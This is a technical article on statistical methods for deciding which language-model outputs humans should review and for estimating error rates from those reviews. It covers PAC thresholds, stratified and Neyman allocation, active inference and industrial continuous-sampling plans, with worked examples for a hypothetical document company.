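This gives 56% after 20 reviews and 93% after 160, both below the 94% needed to release outputs unreviewed. Reviews at that level would continue until 185 had found no errors. Uncertain levels therefore get more reviews at first, even when their early results look good.

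Saketos and colleagues compare a policy that has to learn the accuracy at each confidence level with one that knows the true accuracies from the start. With K confidence levels and T outputs, the learning policy's extra loss grows at worst roughly in proportion to √(KT), so the average extra loss per output shrinks as T grows. The proof assumes that experts are always right and that accuracy at each level never changes, so it does not cover drift.

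### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) identifies the central problem as finding a threshold that keeps the risk below a limit while the system answers as many inputs as possible. Research on learning to defer also covers how a system hands decisions to a human expert. Saketos and colleagues cite early work from 2018 and 2020 that trained the predictor together with the rule for deferring, and a 2024 study that added limits on each expert's workload.

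A review team can set a limit on the error that remains after review and let that limit determine how many outputs it reviews. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. It compares an uncertainty score with two thresholds to decide which of the three labels each input. A system with only one model needs a single threshold, as in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), which *HyPAC* extends. "Probably approximately correct", or PAC, means that the error stays below a chosen limit with a chosen probability.

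Suppose the document company wants a residual error of at most 4% and accepts a 5% chance of missing that target. The team first builds a labelled sample by drawing 1,000 outputs at random and sending each to a reviewer with probability π = 0.5, which produces about 500 labels.

The next step is to estimate the residual error for each possible cut-off. Each labelled output counts 1/π = 2 times. This is inverse-probability weighting, which HyPAC calls importance sampling. An output adds to the residual error only if it is wrong and the cut-off would have released it. If 16 of the labelled errors lie outside the low band, reviewing only the low band would leave an estimated residual error of 16 × 2/1,000 = 3.2%.

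That estimate could be too low by chance, so the team calculates an upper confidence bound by adding 1.645 standard errors. The weighted values are 2 for each of the 16 errors and 0 for everything else. Their standard deviation is 0.25, so the standard error is 0.25/√1,000, or 0.79 percentage points. The bound is 3.2% + 1.3 points = 4.5%, which is above the target.

Finally, the team chooses the cut-off with the fewest reviews among those whose bound is at most 4%. If 8 of the 16 errors are in the high band, reviewing the low and medium bands leaves an estimated residual error of 1.6%, with a bound of 2.5%. This cut-off passes but requires 2,000 reviews a week. Reviewing the low band alone would also have met the target, since the true residual error would be 3.1%, but the sample was too small to establish this. The team would typically need a little over 1,000 labels.

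The order in which the team tests cut-offs also affects the chance of failure. Residual error can only rise as people review less, so the team can start from full review and relax the cut-off until the bound on that error first exceeds the target. The whole search then has at most a 5% chance of choosing a cut-off whose error is above the target. The proof in *HyPAC* describes a search that starts from the least review and stops at the first cut-off to pass. Taken literally, this means that any of the risky cut-offs tested along the way could pass by luck, so the chance of failure could exceed 5%.

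### What the guarantee assumes

The labelled sample must come from the same distribution as the outputs the team will process later, and the human labels must be correct. The bound must also be valid for the sample size. Zeng and colleagues found that the bound used above, which relies on a normal approximation, sometimes let the error exceed the target. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for any sample size, but in this example it would add 7.7 percentage points to the estimate, so even a sample without errors would fail a 4% target. A bound based on betting gave the best balance between error control and cost among the finite-sample bounds they tried.

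The guarantee applies to the average error over all outputs, including reviewed ones. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), which studies LLM judges, instead limits the error rate among the cases the model decides itself. If the company reviews the low and medium bands, the residual error is 1.6% of all outputs but 2.0% of the outputs that customers receive unreviewed, and customers who rely on those outputs need the second figure.

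Zeng and colleagues tested HyPAC on five benchmarks with a 5% error target. The table gives averages over 100 runs, with scores from token probabilities. The last column shows the better of the two results from combining people with a single model.

| Benchmark | Reasoning model's error, alone | HyPAC's error | Cost saved by HyPAC | Cost saved with one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 18.4% | 4.1% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
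| MATH-500 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| MATH-L5 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 72.6% | 63.0% |
| Zebra-Logic (puzzles) | 11.0% | 4.5% | 46.1% | 45.4% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 2.4% | 3.3% | 86.5% | 75.3% |

Average error stayed below 5% in every test. Zeng and colleagues compared this method on three benchmarks with a simpler one that chose thresholds by the estimated error, without adding a margin. The simpler method's error exceeded the target on all three, which supports using an upper bound on the error.

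The reported savings are harder to apply to a review team. Zeng and colleagues measured them in tokens and counted each human label as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer they allowed a model to write. On MATH-500 and HumanEval+, the reasoning model's own error rate was already below 5%, so the large savings there are weak evidence about human review. The figures also leave out the labels used to set the thresholds. For MATH-500, the method needed about 270 labels before it could process 200 test questions. A company could use the same thresholds for many weeks, making the initial labeling a smaller share of the work, provided the inputs and the model did not change.

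Zeng and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary photographs and then applied them to artificially brightened ones. Error stayed below 5% even at the strongest setting, but the cost saved fell from 40.8% at the mildest setting to 20.7% at the strongest. This is probably because the models became less certain, so more images went to people for review. A change that made a model wrong without making it less confident would not trigger those extra reviews.

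A target error rate can also require more reviews than the staff can do. With these confidence bands and 500 reviews a week, the document company can expect a residual error of 3.1% at best. Reaching 2% would take about 1,600 reviews a week, even if the company knew each band's error rate exactly. With fewer reviews, it would need a better model or a score that better separates errors from correct outputs.

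## Measuring the error rate when review rates are unequal

Rules for catching errors send reviewers to risky outputs, so the outputs they see are wrong more often than the rest. If the document company reviews only the low band, reviewers find errors in 40% of the outputs they check, while the true rate for the week is 5.1%. A milder preference for risky outputs also inflates the raw error rate. With 308 reviews in the high band, 124 in the medium band and 68 in the low band, reviewers find about 46 errors in 500 outputs, or 9%.

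This sample gave every output some chance of review, unlike the low-band sample. The company knows each output's chance, so it can correct the estimate.

### Weighting the results

The stratified estimator works out an error rate for each band and then averages these rates, giving each band a weight equal to its share of all outputs:

estimated error rate = Σ W_j × e_j/n_j.

Here W_j is band j's share of the week's outputs, n_j is the number of reviews in the band and e_j is the number of errors found there. Suppose reviewers find 6, 12 and 27 errors in the high, medium and low bands. The estimate is

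0.80 × 6/308 + 0.15 × 12/124 + 0.05 × 27/68 = 5.0%.

The standard error of the estimated overall error rate is √(Σ W_j² p_j(1 − p_j)/n_j), where p_j is the error rate found in band j. For this sample it is 0.80 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 3.4% to 6.6%.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same figure by counting each reviewed output 1/π times, where π is its probability of review. An output from the high band had a review probability of 308/8,000, so it counts 26 times. One from the medium band counts about 12 times, and one from the low band about 7 times. With these weights, the 45 errors give an estimate of about 500 errors among 10,000 outputs. The method works because an output with a review probability of 0.1 appears in a tenth of all possible samples and counts ten times when it does, so its average count is exactly 1. Dobi and colleagues cite papers by Hansen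 and Hurwitz (1943) and Horvitz and Thompson (1952) as the basis for such weights.

Both estimators are unbiased, so their average over all the samples the team might draw equals the true error rate, even when the confidence scores are badly miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives four outputs a score of 0.99 and two outputs a score of 0.60, and one output in each group is wrong. The true error rate is 2/6, or 33%, but the rate calculated from the scores is (4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.40)/6, or 14%. The team draws one output at random from each group, so π is 1/4 for each output in the larger group and 1/2 for each output in the smaller.

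| Output drawn at 0.99 | Output drawn at 0.60 | Chance | Raw share wrong | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 1/8 | 100% | (4 + 2)/6 = 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 1/8 | 50% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Right | Wrong | 3/8 | 50% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Right | Right | 3/8 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | | 37.5% | 33.3% |

A single estimate from two reviews is very rough, but the weighted estimates, unlike the raw shares, average out to the true rate. The calculation does not use the scores 0.99 and 0.60.

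Some systems decide independently whether to review each output instead of fixing the number of reviews in each band. The number of reviews then varies by chance, and the weights of the reviewed outputs no longer add up to exactly 10,000. Dobi and colleagues use a common remedy, which is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by 10,000. If the reviewed outputs have a total weight of 9,600 and the wrong ones have a total weight of 490, the estimate is 490/9,600, or 5.1%, instead of 4.9%. This estimate has a slight bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

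### Neyman allocation

The estimators are unbiased for any set of review probabilities above zero, but some sets give more precise estimates than others. Let S_j be the standard deviation of the results in band j, counting a wrong output as 1 and a right one as 0, so that S_j = √(p_j(1 − p_j)). The variance of the stratified estimate is

Σ W_j² S_j²/n_j.

One more review in band j lowers this sum by about W_j² S_j²/n_j². If the company reviews 5% of each band, which means 400, 75 and 25 outputs, an extra review in the low band lowers the variance 12 times as much as losing one in the high band raises it. The company should therefore move reviews from the high band to the low band until further moves stop helping. That happens when W_j S_j/n_j is the same in every band, and the number of reviews is then

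n_j = n × W_j S_j/Σ W_k S_k,

where n is the total number of reviews. This is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

| Band | Share of outputs (W) | Standard deviation (S) | W × S | Reviews | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.1120 | 308.5 | 3.9% |
| Medium | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.0450 | 124.0 | 8.3% |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.0245 | 67.5 | 13.5% |

Rounding gives the 308, 124 and 68 reviews used above. The standard error is the sum of the W × S column divided by √500, or 0.81 points.

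More than 60% of the reviews go to the high band, the safest one, because it has 16 times as many outputs as the low band. Low-band outputs are much harder to predict, with a standard deviation 3.5 times that of high-band outputs, but the difference in size outweighs this. If the estimated error rate for the high band is one percentage point too low, the overall estimate falls by 0.8 points, compared with 0.05 points for the same mistake in the low band.

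| Plan for 500 reviews | High, medium, low | Standard error | Uniform reviews with the same precision | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 400, 75, 25 on average | 0.98 | 500 | 25.5 |
| Exactly 5% of each band | 400, 75, 25 | 0.91 | 588 | 25.5 |
| Equal numbers | about 167 each | 0.95 | 532 | 86.7 |
| Neyman allocation | 308, 124, 68 | 0.81 | 735 | 45.6 |
| Low band only | 0, 0, 500 | no valid estimate | none | 200 |

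Neyman allocation measures the error rate as precisely as about 735 uniform reviews would, and it catches about 46 errors, some 20 more than uniform sampling. It is not designed to catch errors, and reviewing equal numbers of outputs from each band would catch almost twice as many. For this company, equal numbers would also measure the error rate slightly better than uniform sampling, so a manager who wants both to catch errors and to measure their rate might accept less precision than Neyman allocation gives.

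The formula needs the error rates that the company is trying to measure, so the company has to guess them. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but not biased, because the reviewers' labels still determine the estimated rate in each band. The company can therefore use last month's rates in the formula and still report a valid figure if the rates have since changed.

### A simulated audit of GPT-5.5

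Choi and colleagues tested these allocations on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro. They had the answer key, so they could run each audit 5,000 times, revealing only the sampled labels each time, and compare the estimates with the true accuracy of 80.54%. To form strata, they divided the answers into five equal ranges of stated confidence and merged neighbouring ranges until each had at least 25 answers.

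The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared difference between the estimates and the true value. For an unbiased estimate, it equals the standard error. The results with 200 labels were as follows.

| Allocation | Root-mean-square error, in points |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers in each stratum | 4.56 |
| In proportion to stratum size | 2.46 |
| Neyman, using the true standard deviations | 2.41 |

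Bias was close to zero under every allocation. For simple random sampling, the standard error formula gives √(0.8054 × 0.1946/200), or about 2.8 points. Simple random sampling would need about 59 more labels to match the precision of proportional allocation, and about 70 more to match ideal Neyman allocation. The gain from Neyman allocation is modest, given that in practice it requires estimating the standard deviations first.

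Labeling equal numbers of answers from each stratum did much worse than simple random sampling because most of GPT-5.5's confidence scores were near the top of the range. A stratum with 25 answers out of several thousand can hardly affect overall accuracy, but an equal share of 200 labels would be enough to check all of it, leaving too few labels for the stratum with most of the answers. The document company would not have the same problem, because its smallest band holds 5% of its outputs.

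Neyman allocation improved only slightly on proportional allocation, probably because the standard deviation changes slowly over the middle range of accuracy. It is 0.5 when half the answers are right and still 0.3 when 90% are. At the document company, error rates run from 2% to 40% and the standard deviations differ by a factor of 3.5, so Neyman allocation can help more there.

Choi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance of a large error in the estimate, whatever the accuracy in each stratum. Proportional allocation gives the tightest such limit. For the company's 500 reviews, it guarantees at least a 95% chance that the estimate is within 6.1 percentage points of the true rate. This guarantee is very cautious, since the usual interval extends only 1.8 points either side of the estimate. In the simulation, large errors in the estimate were rarer than the limit allowed.

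### Learning the allocation from a pilot sample

A team without past results can review a small pilot sample and use it to allocate the remaining reviews. Choi and colleagues draw ten outputs from each stratum. If x of m pilot outputs are right, they estimate the stratum's accuracy as (x + 0.5)/(m + 1). The added half keeps the estimated standard deviation above zero when all ten outputs are right. They then allocate the remaining reviews in proportion to the number of outputs left in each stratum times its estimated standard deviation.

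Suppose the document company's pilot finds no errors in the high band, one in the medium band and four in the low band. The estimated standard deviations, in the same order, are 0.21, 0.34 and 0.49, so the company allocates the remaining 470 reviews as 324, 99 and 47. The estimate for the high band is above the true value of 0.14, but the allocation is close to the ideal one.

Pooling the pilot with the later reviews would bias the estimated error rate downward. A band that has unusually few errors in the pilot by chance gets few later reviews, so its low pilot error rate keeps a large weight in the pooled average. A band with unusually many errors gets more later reviews, which dilute its high pilot error rate.

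Choi and colleagues avoid this by using the later sample to estimate errors only among the outputs outside the pilot. In the high band, the ten pilot outputs contained no errors. If reviewers find 7 errors in the 324 later reviews, the estimated total is 0 + 7,990 × 7/324, or about 173 errors. This estimate is unbiased because the later reviews are a random sample of the 7,990 outputs that remained.

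The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the 30 pilot reviews establish the results for only those 30 outputs and barely improve the estimate for the rest. With the allocation above, the standard error is about 0.84 points. The pilot also had an 18% chance of finding at least one error among its ten high-band outputs. If it had found one, the high band would have received 369 of the later reviews, and the standard error would have been about 0.90, hardly better than reviewing 5% of each band without a pilot.

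A company that produces similar documents every week can do better by planning this week's reviews from earlier weeks' results and using all 500 for the new estimate.

### Review probabilities for single outputs

Outputs with scores of 0.97 and 0.999 get the same review rate if both fall in the high band. Suppose the company can identify 800 outputs in that band with an error rate of 11%, leaving 7,200 with an error rate of 1%. The band's average is still 2%, but Neyman allocation over the resulting four groups lowers the standard error from 0.81 to 0.74 percentage points. Zrnic and Candès's method, active statistical inference, goes further and gives every output its own review probability.

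The method also uses a prediction for every output. Let Y be 1 if an output is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let f be a prediction of Y, such as 1 minus the confidence score. Let ξ be 1 if someone reviews the output and 0 otherwise. With N outputs, the estimated error rate is

(1/N) Σ [f + (Y − f) × ξ/π].

The sum starts from the predictions and adds a weighted correction for each reviewed output. Suppose an output has a predicted error probability of f = 0.3 and a review probability of π = 0.1. Without a review, it adds 0.3 to the sum. If a reviewer finds it wrong, it adds 0.3 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3, and if a reviewer finds it right, it adds 0.3 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.7. A wrong output therefore adds 0.1 × 7.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1 on average, and a right one adds 0.1 × (−2.7) + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0. These averages would be the same if f were 0.01 or 0.9, so poor predictions can't bias the estimate.

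They do affect its variance, which is

(1/N) × {Var(Y) + E[(Y − f)² × (1/π − 1)]}.

The Var(Y) term would remain even if people reviewed everything, because the formula treats the week's outputs as a sample from a longer stream. At the document company, this term accounts for a standard error of only 0.22 points. The other term is small if the predictions are accurate or if the outputs with poor predictions have high review probabilities.

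The best rule minimises the average of (Y − f)²/π for a fixed average π. The argument is the same as for Neyman allocation, and the result is

π ∝ √E[(Y − f)² | X],

where X is everything the team knows about the output before review. The review probability should be proportional to the root of the expected squared error of the prediction. If f equals the output's true chance of being wrong, r, this root is √(r(1 − r)), which is the standard deviation from the Neyman formula.

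An output that is almost certainly wrong therefore gets a low review probability. With r = 0.98 the root is 0.14, the same as for an output with r = 0.02. Correcting the output with r = 0.98 would be valuable to the customer, but the company would learn very little about the error rate by checking it.

The expected squared error isn't known in advance, so it has to be estimated. For numerical labels, Zrnic and Candès train a second model to predict the size of the first one's errors. For yes-or-no labels they use the simpler measure 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "yes". When errors are rare, this measure rises too quickly with the chance of error. It is 0.04 for an output with a 2% chance of error and 0.80 for one with a 40% chance, a ratio of 20, while the best rule has a ratio of 3.5. If the document company used this measure, it would review 157, 147 and 196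 outputs from its bands, and the standard error would be 0.98 points, no better than with uniform sampling.

Zrnic and Candès recommend averaging such a rule with uniform sampling, mainly so that tiny review probabilities don't inflate the variance. An equal mixture gives the company 278, 111 and 111 reviews and a standard error of 0.83 points, which is close to the best possible. A team that uses individual scores without checking how risk varies with them should probably start with such a mixture.

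### Prediction-powered inference

If every output has the same review probability, the estimator becomes prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For example, suppose the company's scores predict an error rate of 3.0% for the whole week. Among 500 randomly chosen outputs, the scores predict 3.1% and reviewers find 5.3%. The predictions were 2.2 percentage points too low in the sample, so the estimate for the week is 3.0 + 2.2 = 5.2%.

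With each band's true error rate as the prediction, this method gives the company a standard error of about 0.91 points, the same as reviewing exactly 5% of each band, because both methods remove the variation between bands. Unequal review probabilities reduce the standard error further, to about 0.81 points.

Zrnic and Candès measured separately how much is saved by using a model's predictions and by choosing whom to ask. They used Pew Research Center survey data on Americans' approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election. A model predicted each person's answer from details such as age, education and party. For equally wide intervals, active inference needed over 85% fewer answers than ordinary random sampling for Biden and over 70% fewer for Trump. It needed only about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference, which uses the predictions but chooses people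 at random, so most of the saving came from the predictions.

Such large savings are unlikely for a model's errors, because confidence scores predict errors only moderately well, whereas a person's party strongly predicts whether they approve of a president. With Neyman allocation, the document company needs 500 reviews instead of the 735 required by uniform sampling, a reduction of about a third.

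Active inference can also give wider intervals than uniform sampling with the same predictions. Zrnic and Candès found that this could happen when they trained the survey model on only ten answers and chose people by its uncertainty. Updating the model after every 100 new answers solved the problem, and active inference then needed about 30% to 35% fewer answers than prediction-powered inference. The intervals remain valid with these updates if each review probability depends only on earlier results.

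The glide-py software guide *Uncertainty scores available* simulates an LLM judge checking 2,200 conversations for false statements. The true error rate is set at 10%, but the judge's labels alone give an estimate of 4.7% (95% interval 3.8% to 5.6%). With a budget of 200 human labels, the random draw selects 183 conversations. Inverse-probability weighting of the human labels alone gives 7.5% (interval 3.7% to 11.3%), and adding the judge's labels gives 8.8% (interval 5.2% to 12.3%).

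Both corrected intervals contain the true rate, but the judge's narrow interval does not. The combined estimate is only as precise as one from 208 human labels, a gain of 25 labels. Because the judge's uncertainty barely varies, review probabilities range only from 7.9% to 10.1%. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from the judge's labels rather than from varying the review probabilities.

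### Using stated confidence to choose human labels

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) applies active inference to language models that label text for social scientists. GPT-4o first labels each text, for example as polite or impolite, and a second prompt asks how likely that label is to be right. People label a few texts, and a separate model learns from these how large GPT-4o's error tends to be at each level of confidence. A text's probability of human review is proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error. This method, called confidence-driven inference, doesn't require calibrated confidence, because the separate model learns how large the error tends to be when GPT-4o states a confidence of, say, 0.9.

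The researchers also multiply every GPT-4o label by a number λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives the estimator above, and setting λ = 0 ignores GPT-4o's labels and uses only the weighted human ones. Power tuning chooses the λ with the lowest estimated variance. This prevents bad GPT-4o labels from making the estimate worse than it would be without them, but it can't make up for badly chosen review probabilities.

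They tested the method on 5,480 online requests, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles. The table shows the gain in effective sample size from 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means the estimate was as precise as one from 650 randomly chosen human labels. The comparison method also combined human and GPT-4o labels, but it sampled uniformly and kept λ at 1. The last column shows how often 90% intervals based on GPT-4o's labels alone contained the value calculated from all the human labels.

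| Quantity estimated | Confidence-driven gain | Gain with uniform sampling | GPT-4o alone: intervals correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and stance on warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

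The two shares at the bottom are the closest to an error rate. For these, choosing texts by confidence added 9 and 3 percentage points to the gain from uniform sampling, but the gains varied by 6 to 11 points between trials. Some of this added gain may also come from power tuning, which the comparison method lacked. For shares, then, the evidence that confidence improved the choice of texts is weak, though combining human and GPT-4o labels clearly helped.

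The gain of 319% is even weaker evidence about confidence. For both politeness effects, the review probability also depended on how much each text could influence the estimated effect, so the method could favour texts with the relevant words. Estimating an error rate offers no such advantage, because every output counts equally.

Gligorić and colleagues also tested the effect of adding random noise to the confidence scores for the headlines. The gain shrank as the noise grew but stayed positive, and the intervals still contained the reference value in at least about 90% of trials. This matches the theory, in which the confidence scores affect only the precision of the estimate.

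### Strata based on the model's answers

Confidence isn't always the best way to form strata. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues studied models that grade how relevant a document is to a search query. They wanted to estimate how far a model's grades were from human grades on average, using as few human grades as possible. They simulated this with three models on three collections that already had human grades, and sampled each stratum in proportion to its size until the 95% margin of error was at most 0.05 of a grade.

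The model's grade predicted its mistakes better than the grade's token probability did. Using one stratum per grade reduced the number of human grades needed by 22% to 76% compared with simple random sampling. For Llama 3.1 8B on the Robust 2004 collection, the number fell from 1,045 to 246. Adding token probability to form more strata gave the largest reduction, 86%, from 824 to 115 for Qwen3 30B on the same collection. These figures are averages of only ten runs, and stopping as soon as an interval looks narrow enough can favour samples whose intervals are narrow by chance.

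Proportional sampling removes the variance between strata, so how much it helps depends on how well the strata separate large errors from small ones. The document company's bands account for about 15% of the variance in its results. The company could also base strata on the extracted data, such as a separate stratum for invoices where the model left the tax field blank, as long as it defines them before drawing the sample.

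The best plan also depends on the quantity the team wants to estimate. Merlo and colleagues repeated the test for Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. On two collections, using one stratum per grade reduced the number of human grades needed by up to 20%. On Robust 2004, it required more grades than simple random sampling for all three models (1,782 instead of 1,298 for Mistral 7B). They attribute this to the uneven strata, since the models had marked over 85% of the documents irrelevant and the method used to estimate kappa needs a substantial sample from every stratum.

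### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Pinterest's system also uses unequal probabilities, on a much larger scale. It measures the share of views that go to violating items, so an item seen by a million people matters more than one seen by ten. Dobi and colleagues give each item a sampling weight that rises with its views and its risk score, and the chance of picking an item on any one draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all items. They then divide each sampled item's views by that chance. The estimate is the sum of the results for violating items divided by the sum for all sampled items. The document company could use the same calculation to measure the share of invoiced money that appears on wrong invoices.

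Over a year of daily runs, adding risk scores to the weights raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 for three policies, compared with sampling by views alone. These factors overstate the gain in precision. At the document company, reviewing equal numbers from each band finds 3.4 times as many errors as uniform sampling, but lowers the standard error only from 0.98 to 0.95. Very uneven weights can reduce precision, so Dobi and colleagues also report an effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the weighted number of views for each sampled item. If 100 items have equal values of a, the effective size is 100. If one item's value is 50 times as large as each of the others, the effective size falls to about 9.

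The three policies use 50,000, 100,000 and 10,000 labels a day. The system has an 80% chance of detecting relative changes of 6.0%, 6.5% and 5.0%, respectively, between two seven-day averages. A 6% change would be a rise from 2.00% to 2.12% of views. This precision is affordable because a language model does the labelling, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for the model's labelling mistakes. Dobi and colleagues say that labelling quality and shifts in topics often cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling does, and that more labels alone would not help in those cases.

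The company stores each sampled item's views by country, part of the site and age of the content. Staff can estimate the rate for any of these groups from the same sample, although the interval will be wide for a small group. When engineers replace the model that produces the risk scores, they run the measurement with both the old and new scores and check that the two estimates agree within their sampling error. A review team could make the same check whenever it changes its confidence score, since a new score should change the width of the interval but not the error rate.

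## Raising and lowering review rates as results come in

A team that plans this week's reviews from earlier results must decide how fast to react to new ones. Doubling the review rate after a single wrong output would make the workload keep changing by chance, but waiting until a rise in errors is certain could let hundreds of wrong outputs reach customers. Factories dealt with the same problem decades ago, and their inspection rules show how reacting to results affects both the workload and the errors that get through.

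### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge published a quality-control plan for goods that come off a production line one at a time. Inspectors check every item until i items in a row are good, then check only a random fraction f. When they find a bad item, they go back to checking every item (Hryniewicz, 2011, *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*).

The long-run review rate depends on how long each phase lasts. Let p be the error rate of a language model's outputs and q = 1 − p. Once reviewers have seen i − 1 right outputs in a row, the next output completes the run with probability q, and otherwise they start again. The average number of outputs needed for a run of i is therefore u_i = (u_{i−1} + 1)/q, with u_0 = 0, which gives

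u = (1 − qⁱ)/(p qⁱ).

In the sampling phase, the chance that an output is both wrong and reviewed is fp. The phase lasts 1/(fp) outputs on average, of which reviewers check 1/p. The long-run review rate is then

(u + 1/p)/(u + 1/(fp)) = f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ).

The table uses f = 5% and i = 50.

| Error rate | Average length of full review, in outputs | Average length of sampling, in outputs | Review rate | Residual error |
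|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 2,000 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 87 | 1,000 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 240 | 400 | 41% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 1,930 | 200 | 91% | 0.9% |

Residual error is at most about 3% at any error rate, because few errors can get through when they are rare, and reviewers check nearly everything when they are common.

The plan limits errors but not workload. At the document company's overall error rate of 5.1%, it would require about 4,200 reviews a week, more than eight times what the staff can do. Using it only in the high-confidence band, where 2% of outputs are wrong, would require about 1,000. Setting i = 20 and f = 2% would cut that to about 240, but the band's residual error could then reach 10% if its error rate rose to 14%.

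A single error triggers full review, so the workload also changes often. Hryniewicz describes a less strict version that Dodge and Torrey published in 1951. Reviewers keep sampling after the first error and return to full review only if they find another within the next k sampled outputs. With k = 50 and the other numbers unchanged, the review rate at a 1% error rate falls from 8.0% to 5.9%, but the highest possible residual error rises from 3.0% to 3.8%. In Lieberman and Solomon's 1955 plan, the sampling rate falls in several steps as good results accumulate.

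All these limits assume that reviewers catch and correct every wrong output they check. They also assume that items are independent and equally likely to be defective, a condition that Derman, Johns and Lieberman call statistical control in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*.

### Switching rules for batches

Many factories check a random sample from each batch of goods and accept the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. Tightened inspection usually keeps the sample the same size but allows fewer defects, while reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. The table gives the rules for moving between these levels in the American military standard MIL-STD-105E and its international successor, ISO 2859-1. The rules come from SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* and *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*.

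| Change | MIL-STD-105E | ISO 2859-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 rejections in 5 consecutive batches | 2 rejections in 5 or fewer consecutive batches |
| Tightened to normal | 5 acceptable batches in a row | 5 acceptable batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | 10 acceptable batches in a row | Switching score of at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 rejection | 1 rejection |
| End of sampling inspection | 5 consecutive batches still under tightened inspection | 5 rejections under tightened inspection |

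The switching score rises with each good batch and returns to zero after a poor one. In both standards, it takes a much longer record to qualify for reduced inspection than to lose it. According to ISO (1999), an edition of the international standard, the rules are meant to protect the customer when quality falls and to provide an incentive to cut inspection costs when quality is good. The standard applies to data and records as well as manufactured goods, but it is designed mainly for a continuing series of batches.

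Suppose the document company treats each working day's 1,600 high-confidence outputs as a batch and, using invented limits, reviews 80 at random and accepts the batch if no more than four are wrong. At the usual error rate of 2%, reviewers reject about 2% of batches, and the chance of moving to tightened inspection in a five-day week is 0.5%. If the error rate doubles to 4%, they reject about 22% of batches, and the weekly chance of tightening rises to 30%. The company would therefore rarely tighten inspection by chance, but it could easily take several weeks to do so after the error rate doubled.

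tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* proposes the same approach for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as changing software. The post cites a study of popular open-source projects in which 61% of the code changes proposed by agents had no recorded review. It recommends forming batches from a single workflow, because different workflows have different error rates, and setting a tolerable error rate for each kind of output, such as 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. If a sample fails, people check the rest of the batch and audit the workflow's recent output. This is a proposal, with no results from a deployment. At the document company, checking the rest of one rejected batch would take 1,520 reviews, three weeks' capacity, so the team would need a cheaper response, such as holding the batch back and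 running it again with an older model.

Skip-lot sampling saves more work by leaving whole batches uninspected. SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* describes it as Dodge's plan applied to batches instead of single items. The skip-lot standard, ISO (2005), has procedures for qualifying the supplier and the product, changing the inspection frequency, and interrupting the scheme. The latest edition of the main standard, ISO (2026), lists skip-lot sampling alongside normal, tightened and reduced inspection. Skip-lot sampling seems a poor fit for language models. If a faulty prompt is in use for one day and reviewers skip that day's batch, they will see none of its errors. Reviewing even a few outputs from every batch would give them a chance of finding some.

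### Clusters and sudden changes

Errors in language model outputs are often not independent. A supplier may send five invoices together, and if the model misreads the layout once, it will probably misread all five. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, in bursts of five after every 95 correct ones. Under Dodge's plan with f = 5% and i = 50, reviewers are always back to sampling when the next burst begins, and on average 4.3 of its five errors get through. The residual error rate is therefore 4.3%, above the plan's supposed limit of 3%.

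Longer clusters have the opposite effect. If the same errors came in runs of 100 after every 1,900 correct outputs, about 19 errors from each run would get through before reviewers found one and began checking everything, leaving a residual error of only 0.9%.

Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a limit even without statistical control, though a different one. In the worst case, every output is wrong during sampling and right during full review. On average, 19 wrong outputs pass before reviewers find one, and 50 right outputs follow, so 19 of every 70 outputs (27%) are uncaught errors. Hryniewicz cites a 1965 paper by White, which shows that this worst case requires an all-knowing "evil demon" trying to outwit the inspector. Short bursts of errors are a much more realistic concern.

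A new prompt or model version changes all the outputs at once. In 1964, Hillier modeled a sudden change as a process that runs at an acceptable error rate and then jumps to a worse one. Hryniewicz calls this much more realistic than the worst case with the demon. Hillier calculated how many errors can get through beyond those the long-run limit allows. For f = 5% and i = 50, his formula gives an average of at most about 16. Keeping the number this small depends on returning to full review, which the document company can't do.

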